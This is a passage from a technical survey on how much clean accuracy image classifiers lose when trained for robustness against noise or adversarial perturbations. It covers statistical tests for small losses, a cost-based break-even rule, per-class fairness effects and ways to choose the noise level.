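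Xu and colleagues find that memorising rare pictures can itself lower accuracy. When they removed the rare pictures, about 40% of the training set, clean accuracy on typical test pictures rose from 85% to 92%, and robust accuracy from 44% to 52%. For example, a robust network that learns the features of an unusual plate that looks like an apple may start to confuse the two classes. Ordinary training did not show this effect. However, memorisation gradually raised clean accuracy on rare test pictures to about 40%, so removing all rare pictures would also do harm.

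In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed pictures from the CIFAR-10 training set and measured the effect on an adversarially trained network. Removing the 10,000 hardest pictures lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7% and raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%. Removing the 10,000 easiest left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.3%.

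They also trained networks on only the hardest or only the easiest 10,000:

| Training pictures | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 78.5% | 61.6% | 39.6% |
| Hardest 10,000 | 77.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

With ordinary training, networks learn about as much from the hard pictures as from the easy ones, but with adversarial training, almost nothing they learn from the hard pictures carries over to new ones. The two sets are the same size, so the number of examples alone does not determine the loss of accuracy. It also depends on whether adversarial training can use the features in those examples.

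Better guidance during training can recover some of this information. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) attributes part of the lost accuracy to images whose features are hard to learn during adversarial training. Starting from an ordinary network's weights and using softened versions of its predictions as labels reduced this loss of accuracy, so the data and the network's size did not make all of it unavoidable.

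### Why underfitting does not identify the penalty

Low training accuracy is consistent with the regularisation explanation, because a penalty on steep slopes discourages fitting an example that lies close to another class. But too few weights, random steps, a flawed objective or a failure of optimisation can also lower training accuracy. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) finds that adversarial training on random labels may not converge even when the network has enough capacity to fit them.

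High training accuracy does not rule out the penalty either, because when many functions fit all the examples, the penalty can select a flat one that makes more mistakes on new inputs. A network can also fit perturbed training examples well without learning a robust rule. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) proves that a network that can classify clean inputs accurately needs relatively few extra weights to memorise robust answers around its training points, whereas a classifier that is robust everywhere may need exponentially many.

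Most of this evidence comes from adversarial training. For salt-and-pepper noise, Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues report a training accuracy above 99% for the ordinary network but give no figure for the noise-trained networks. It is therefore unknown whether those networks underfit, although this would be one of the easiest things to check.

### An invented diagnosis

Suppose an ordinary network has 93.0% clean accuracy and a noise-trained network of the same design has 91.0%. All the figures in this example are fictional. Each accuracy is the average of ten runs and has a standard error of 0.1 points. Three tests, applied one after another, divide the two-point loss:

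| Change | Ordinary network | Robust network | Loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 91.0% | 2.0 | – |
| Replace noise with its average penalty | 93.0% | 91.4% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Also enlarge both networks | 93.5% | 92.5% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Also finish without the penalty | 93.5% | 93.3% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On a first reading, random steps account for 0.4 points of the lost accuracy, a shortage of weights for 0.6 and the penalty for 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is too small to distinguish from chance, because the difference between two of these accuracies has a standard error of about 0.14.

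The smaller network loses the 0.6 points only because it cannot accurately represent the flat function that the penalty requires. Those points could reasonably be counted as an effect of the penalty, which would raise its share to 1.4 points. But if robust accuracy fell from 90% to 70% during the clean finish, the last 0.8 points could equally be due to a conflict in the data. Separating the penalty's effect from such a conflict would take a method that recovered clean accuracy without giving up robustness.

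The shares also depend on the order of the tests. Suppose the researchers had enlarged the networks first:

| | Loss with noise | Loss with average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller networks | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Larger networks | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Enlarging the networks now removes 0.9 points, and replacing the noise removes only 0.1. The causes interact, because random steps do more harm in the smaller network. Averaging over both orders gives 0.75 points for size and 0.25 for randomness, but this is only a convention for dividing up the interaction, and reporting all four losses is more informative.

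### Learning rate, training length and early stopping

Small differences in training could change how much of the accuracy loss we attribute to each cause. Fort and colleagues found that using several copies of each picture made little difference at low learning rates and helped at high ones. A researcher who used one high learning rate throughout would therefore blame random training steps for a loss that better tuning could avoid. In Wiemann and colleagues' experiments, rescaling the noisy steps alone changed clean accuracy by up to 2.7 points.

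Training length matters because noise can slow learning. In Fort and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, networks needed 256 epochs to reach their best accuracy with one copy per picture and 128 with 16 copies. Stopping both at 128 would have exaggerated the accuracy lost to randomness. When Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues trained their ordinary network for longer, it improved most on cats, its worst class, from 83.7% to 87.7%. If noise makes difficult classes slower to learn, some of the two-point loss may be due to unfinished training.

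Early stopping can make a network look as if it underfits. Lee and colleagues' adversarially trained networks began to memorise hard pictures after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, and robust test accuracy then declined. Researchers who select the version with the best robust accuracy therefore get one that has not yet fitted those pictures. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that the later decline is worse at larger perturbation limits, so early stopping may also exaggerate how much training accuracy falls as the limit rises. To check for this, researchers can report clean training and test accuracy for both the selected and final versions.

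## When the loss is small enough to accept

An engineer needs to know that a loss of clean accuracy is real before deciding whether to accept it. Suppose a network classifies 95% of 10,000 test pictures correctly. Its accuracy would vary slightly across similar test sets of that size, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.95\times0.05/10{,}000}$, or 0.22 percentage points. If researchers tested two such networks on separate sets, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of 0.31 points, and they could easily miss a true loss of half a point.

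### Testing for a small loss

Testing both networks on the same pictures makes the comparison more precise. Pictures that both get right, or both get wrong, don't show which network is better. Of the $N$ pictures, let $b$ be the number that only the ordinary network gets right and $c$ the number that only the robust one gets right. The loss is $(b-c)/N$, and if the networks are equally accurate, its standard error is $\sqrt{b+c}/N$.

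For example, if $b$ is 225 and $c$ is 175, the loss is 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.2. If the two networks were equally accurate, a split at least this unfavourable to the robust one would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Treating the two accuracies as independent would put that probability above 5%. The paired comparison is McNemar's test, from 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use an exact one-sided version to check whether compressing a language model has damaged it, and find that it can detect losses as small as 0.3 points.

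A compressed model gives mostly the same answers as the original, which makes the test very sensitive. Separately trained networks disagree more, and Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, cites the finding that two such networks disagree about as often as each is wrong. At 95% accuracy they would disagree on roughly 5% of pictures, so pairing would reduce the standard error only from 0.31 to about 0.22 points.

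Failing to find a significant loss does not show that there is none, because the test set may be too small to detect it. Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, therefore also ran an equivalence test on two classifiers of endoscopy pictures. They chose a margin of 3 points and checked that the 90% confidence interval for the difference, −0.33 to 1.18 points, lay inside it. That margin would be too wide for the small losses considered here, since a two-point loss could pass the test. In the example above, the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.83 points, so the loss is probably real and probably smaller than one point.

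Random variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty. Jordan trained a network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with identical settings. Accuracy averaged 94.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. These differences were mostly luck, since the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test set beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Averaging several runs removes most of this luck. However, Jordan found real differences between runs when the test data differed from the training data, so measuring the gain in robust accuracy may take more runs than measuring the loss of clean accuracy.

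A researcher who tries twenty training settings for the robust network and one for the ordinary network can hide a small loss of clean accuracy, so both should get the same number of attempts. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found that the search for good settings caused about as much variation in results as the random initial weights, and that the choice of training data caused more than either.

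### A break-even rule

Suppose robust training lowers clean accuracy by $D$ points and raises accuracy on perturbed inputs by $G$ points. A share $q$ of inputs is perturbed, and an error on a perturbed input costs $k$ times as much as one on a clean input. Per 100 inputs, the robust network makes $(1-q)D$ more errors on clean inputs and $qG$ fewer on perturbed ones. It pays when $qkG$ exceeds $(1-q)D$, which gives

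$$q>\frac{D}{D+kG}$$

For $G=20$, the perturbed share must exceed:

| Clean-accuracy loss D | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 2 points | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 8 points | 28.6% | 3.8% |

The gain in robustness matters as much as the loss of clean accuracy. In the German Aerospace Center's experiment, training on the strongest salt-and-pepper noise lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points and raised accuracy on equally noisy pictures by about 66. If errors on clean and noisy pictures are equally serious, this training is worthwhile when more than 2.9% of pictures are that noisy. In Bunzel's figures, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points on average and raises accuracy under attack by about 53. If an error under attack is $k$ times as serious as a clean error, the training is worthwhile when more than about 13% of pictures are attacked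 at $k=1$, or 1.5% at $k=10$.

The same rule can compare two robust networks. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained a wide residual network on a mixture of clean images and attacks of several strengths. Halving the weight on clean images lowered clean accuracy from 94.6% to 94.2% and raised accuracy under attacks of strength 8/255 from 46.6% to 48.3%. If errors on clean and attacked inputs are equally harmful, that change is worthwhile only when more than 18% of inputs are attacked at this strength. For a ResNet-18, the larger weight on clean images involved no trade-off, because it gave better results at every strength tested.

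Overestimating $G$ makes the rule too favourable to robust training. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that some models only appear robust because their confidence is extremely high or low, which can keep an attack from finding the most damaging change. Rescaling the over-confident models' scores sharply reduced their measured robustness. If the true gain is 5 points instead of 20, the break-even share for a one-point loss rises from 4.8% to 16.7%.

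Bunzel does not combine clean and robust accuracy into one score, because any such score hides information. The rule does combine them, but people who know the deployment choose $q$ and $k$. They can also include computation by changing the numerator to $D+h$, where the computation for 100 inputs counts as much as $h$ clean errors.

### Attackers who choose when to attack

A fixed share describes sensor noise fairly well, because the noise arrives at much the same rate whichever network is in use. Attackers, however, respond to the network. If an ordinary network is easy to fool, one success may attract many more attempts, so the past rate of attacks is a poor guide. If a robust network makes attacks fail, attackers may give up. An operator who then saw few attacks and applied the rule might remove the protection that had discouraged the attackers.

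Attackers can also raise $k$ by picking the inputs on which an error does the most harm, and lower $G$ by picking the changes that the network handles worst. An operator therefore needs to estimate how often each network would be attacked, and how often those attacks would succeed, once attackers had adapted to it.

### Losses hidden by the average

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* that attackers can concentrate on the weakest class, and give the example of a driving system whose weakest class is "human". Adversarial training tends to make weak classes weaker, even on clean inputs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured this in *To be Robust or to be Fair* with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column applies the break-even rule to their figures for each class, assuming equal costs.

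| Class | Ordinary clean error | Robust clean error | Clean-accuracy loss | Gain under attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 points | 17.3 points | 58% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 points | 33.5 points | 34% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 points | 65.7 points | 6% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 points | 59.2 points | 5% |

The network loses the most clean accuracy on images of cats and gains the least protection on them. Someone who mainly needs to recognise ships might accept it, but someone who needs to recognise cats probably should not.

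Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with two equally common Gaussian classes, one more spread out than the other. The robust boundary moves towards the spread-out class, which is already the harder one to classify. In one dimension, let the class means be −2 and 2 and the standard deviations 1 and 2. The most accurate single boundary has an error of 4.9% on the first class and 12.1% on the second. Protecting against input changes of up to 0.5 changes these errors to 2.8% and 14.9%. The average error rises by only about 0.35 percentage points, but the harder class's error rises by 2.8 points. Training on Gaussian noise with $\sigma=1$ moves the boundary nearly as far, so noise can also shift errors to the harder class while the average loss stays small.

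Benz and colleagues found that different architectures have trouble with much the same classes, and suggested that those classes, such as cats and dogs, share features. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) cites evidence that even the cropping and colour changes used in ordinary training help some ImageNet classes more than others.

Newer methods narrow the gap but don't close it. In a comparison in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), standard adversarial training lowered average clean accuracy from 94.6% to 84.0%, and accuracy on the worst class from 86.3% to 63.9%. Balanced adversarial training, which tries to reduce differences between classes, reached 86.7% and 72.3%. It also did slightly better under AutoAttack, on average and on the worst class. *GF-Score* (2026) gives a way to measure such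 gaps in a trained model without retraining or attacking it.

A small overall loss can hide a large loss on a rare class. If a class makes up 2% of inputs and its accuracy falls by 20 points, that lowers overall accuracy by only 0.4 points. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) reports that the overall loss from adversarial training shrinks as classes become more unbalanced. The proposed reason is that both the ordinary and the robust classifier then mostly predict the common class. A small loss on such data therefore doesn't show that the robust classifier works well on the rare class.

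The groups that matter may also be groups of people. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained classifiers to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Adversarial training lowered the clean balanced accuracy of a logistic regression model (the average of its accuracies on high and low earners) from 76.5% to 74.0%. The gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners stayed at about 19 points. But among actual high earners, the gap between the shares of men and women correctly identified grew from 12 to 17 points. The size of that increase is uncertain, because there were only three runs and the standard deviations were more than 4 points. Limiting the first gap during training roughly halved it, but lowered clean balanced accuracy to 69.1%.

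Robust training also changes a network's confidence, which matters when a system passes doubtful cases to a person. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 robust networks with ordinary counterparts and found that the robust ones were less confident in their wrong answers, even on clean pictures. That can make errors easier to catch and so offset part of the accuracy loss.

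Their calibration figures are harder to interpret. They report an average calibration error of 0.67 for ordinary networks on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.19 for robust ones. An over-confident classifier that is right 95% of the time can be off by at most about 0.05 on average, so the figures probably measure something else. They also note that robust models are not always better calibrated on clean data.

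### Two deployments

Suppose a camera sorts 10,000 objects a day, a faulty sensor adds strong salt-and-pepper noise to 10% of the pictures, and all errors are equally bad. This scenario is invented, but the accuracies come from the experiments above. Training on noise adds 180 errors on the 9,000 clean pictures and prevents 660 on the noisy ones, so the camera makes 480 fewer errors a day. Adversarial training, with its 7.9-point loss, would add 711 errors on the clean pictures, so it would increase total errors even if it handled the sensor noise equally well.

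In the second deployment, a classifier screens a million pictures a month for fraud. A hundred of them come from attackers, and each successful attack does as much harm as 5,000 ordinary errors. Adversarial training adds about 79,000 errors on clean pictures. If it stops 53 attacks that would have fooled the ordinary network, it prevents as much harm as 265,000 errors would cause, far more than it adds, even though attacks make up only 0.01% of inputs.

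Now suppose each of the hundred attackers can try up to five pictures and needs only one success. If the attempts are independent, the robust network stops all five with probability $0.53^5$, or about 4%. It therefore stops about four attackers and saves roughly 21,000, far less than it costs. Blocking attackers after their first failure would restore most of the benefit, so in this deployment a limit on retries matters more than a few points of robust accuracy.

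### Choosing the noise level

To choose $\sigma$, engineers can train networks at several noise levels and compare them on validation data, which they keep separate from both the training and test sets. The validation data should include clean pictures and pictures with the kinds of noise expected in use. For each network, the expected cost per input is

$$(1-q)\,e_{\text{clean}}+qk\,e_{\text{perturbed}}$$

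where each $e$ is an error rate. The best $\sigma$ is the one with the lowest cost, provided that no important class falls below an acceptable accuracy. A final check on the test set is necessary because the winner of many comparisons is usually partly lucky.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment that combined noise with mixup, raising the additive noise from $\sigma=0.1$ to $\sigma=0.4$ lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points and raised accuracy under the strongest test noise by 18.9 points. Raising it again to 0.8 lowered clean accuracy by another 0.6 points and raised accuracy under that test noise by another 11.1. If errors on clean and noisy pictures are equally bad, the best of these three levels is $\sigma=0.1$ when fewer than about 0.5% of pictures are that noisy, 0.4 when between 0.5% and 5% are, and 0.8 when more are. The 0.5% threshold is unreliable because the 0.1-point loss could be due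 to chance.

Some networks already tolerate the expected noise. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) add Gaussian noise to the inputs of a trained network, raising $\sigma$ in small steps. They plot the error, fit an S-shaped curve, and identify the range in which error grows slowly. If the expected noise falls within that range, training with noise may help little. The curve describes only one trained network, so it can't replace training and comparing several.

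For randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10, the average guaranteed radius peaks near $\sigma=0.5$, but raising the noise to that level may not be worth the loss of accuracy. When Mohapatra and colleagues raised $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 0.5, the average radius grew only from 0.42 to 0.51, while accuracy on the worst class fell from 55% to 42%.

A published noise level is only a starting point. *Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) searched for good settings for many kinds of noise and found that the best kind depended on the task. AugMix did well on images, dropout on text, and Gaussian noise on predicting numbers from tables. Good settings often transferred between data sets of the same type but not to other types. The study also found it hard to optimise accuracy and calibration together.

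Sometimes a setting chosen by validation has no trade-off. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) describes choosing the strength of adversarial training on a validation set of recordings. The chosen strength improved results on clean audio for both architectures tested. $D$ is then negative, and leaving aside the computation needed for training, adversarial training is useful even if no input is ever perturbed.

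### Alternatives to one robust network

Detecting perturbed inputs can be better than robust training when such inputs are rare and a person can examine the suspicious ones. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs, and having to check one is a tenth as bad as making an error. The false alarms are then as bad as losing 0.1 points of clean accuracy. But an attacker may fool the detector too. Grabinski and colleagues used the confidence of robust networks to reject many wrong answers, but this worked poorly against attacks unlike those used in training.

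Random noise is often easy to recognise, so a system can route noisy pictures to a noise-trained network and the rest to an ordinary one. If the router misdirects 5% of clean pictures and the noise-trained network is two points less accurate on them, the system loses only 0.1 points of clean accuracy. Averaging the two networks' predictions, as MixedNUTS does, avoids relying on a router that an attacker could target.

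Routing can also save computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a version of their method that runs the quick check first and the full smoothing procedure only on pictures that fail it. On ImageNet, this reduced the average number of network runs per picture from 2,000 to 829. It approved 72% of pictures, compared with 70% for the full procedure alone, but its guarantee is still the weaker, average one.

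Ordinary training is the better choice if perturbations are rare and the errors they cause do little harm, if a network trained that way is already robust to them, or if someone can remove their cause. In the first deployment, replacing the faulty sensor would prevent the errors without any loss of clean accuracy.

### A fair premium or an unacceptable loss

Bunzel suggests that a two-point loss may be acceptable in exchange for protection against attacks, whereas a ten-point loss may make a model unusable. The argument for accepting the smaller loss is that it is known in advance, while the failures it prevents can be severe, like the ordinary network's collapse under salt-and-pepper noise. Test accuracy is also an imperfect guide to performance in use. When Asare and colleagues tested their endoscopy classifiers on images from another collection, accuracy fell by 13 to 17 points. A one-point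 difference on the original test set seems minor by comparison, although training on noise would not necessarily have prevented the larger drop.

The argument against accepting any loss is that errors on clean inputs affect ordinary users every day, whether or not an attack ever comes. At 100 million inputs a day, a one-point loss of accuracy means a million more errors, and they may be concentrated in classes or groups that the system already served poorly. A patient whose clear scan is misread does not benefit from the system's resistance to noise. Small losses are also often avoidable, as the bird-sound classifiers and the alternating noise schedule show.

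That last point is a strong reason to try weaker noise, better tuning and routing before accepting a loss. But if a loss remains and the perturbations are common or dangerous, keeping the ordinary network causes more harm. A rule against any loss is also impossible to verify exactly. If two networks disagree on 5% of pictures and show no difference in accuracy, you would need about 135,000 test pictures to establish with 95% confidence that the true loss is below 0.1 points.
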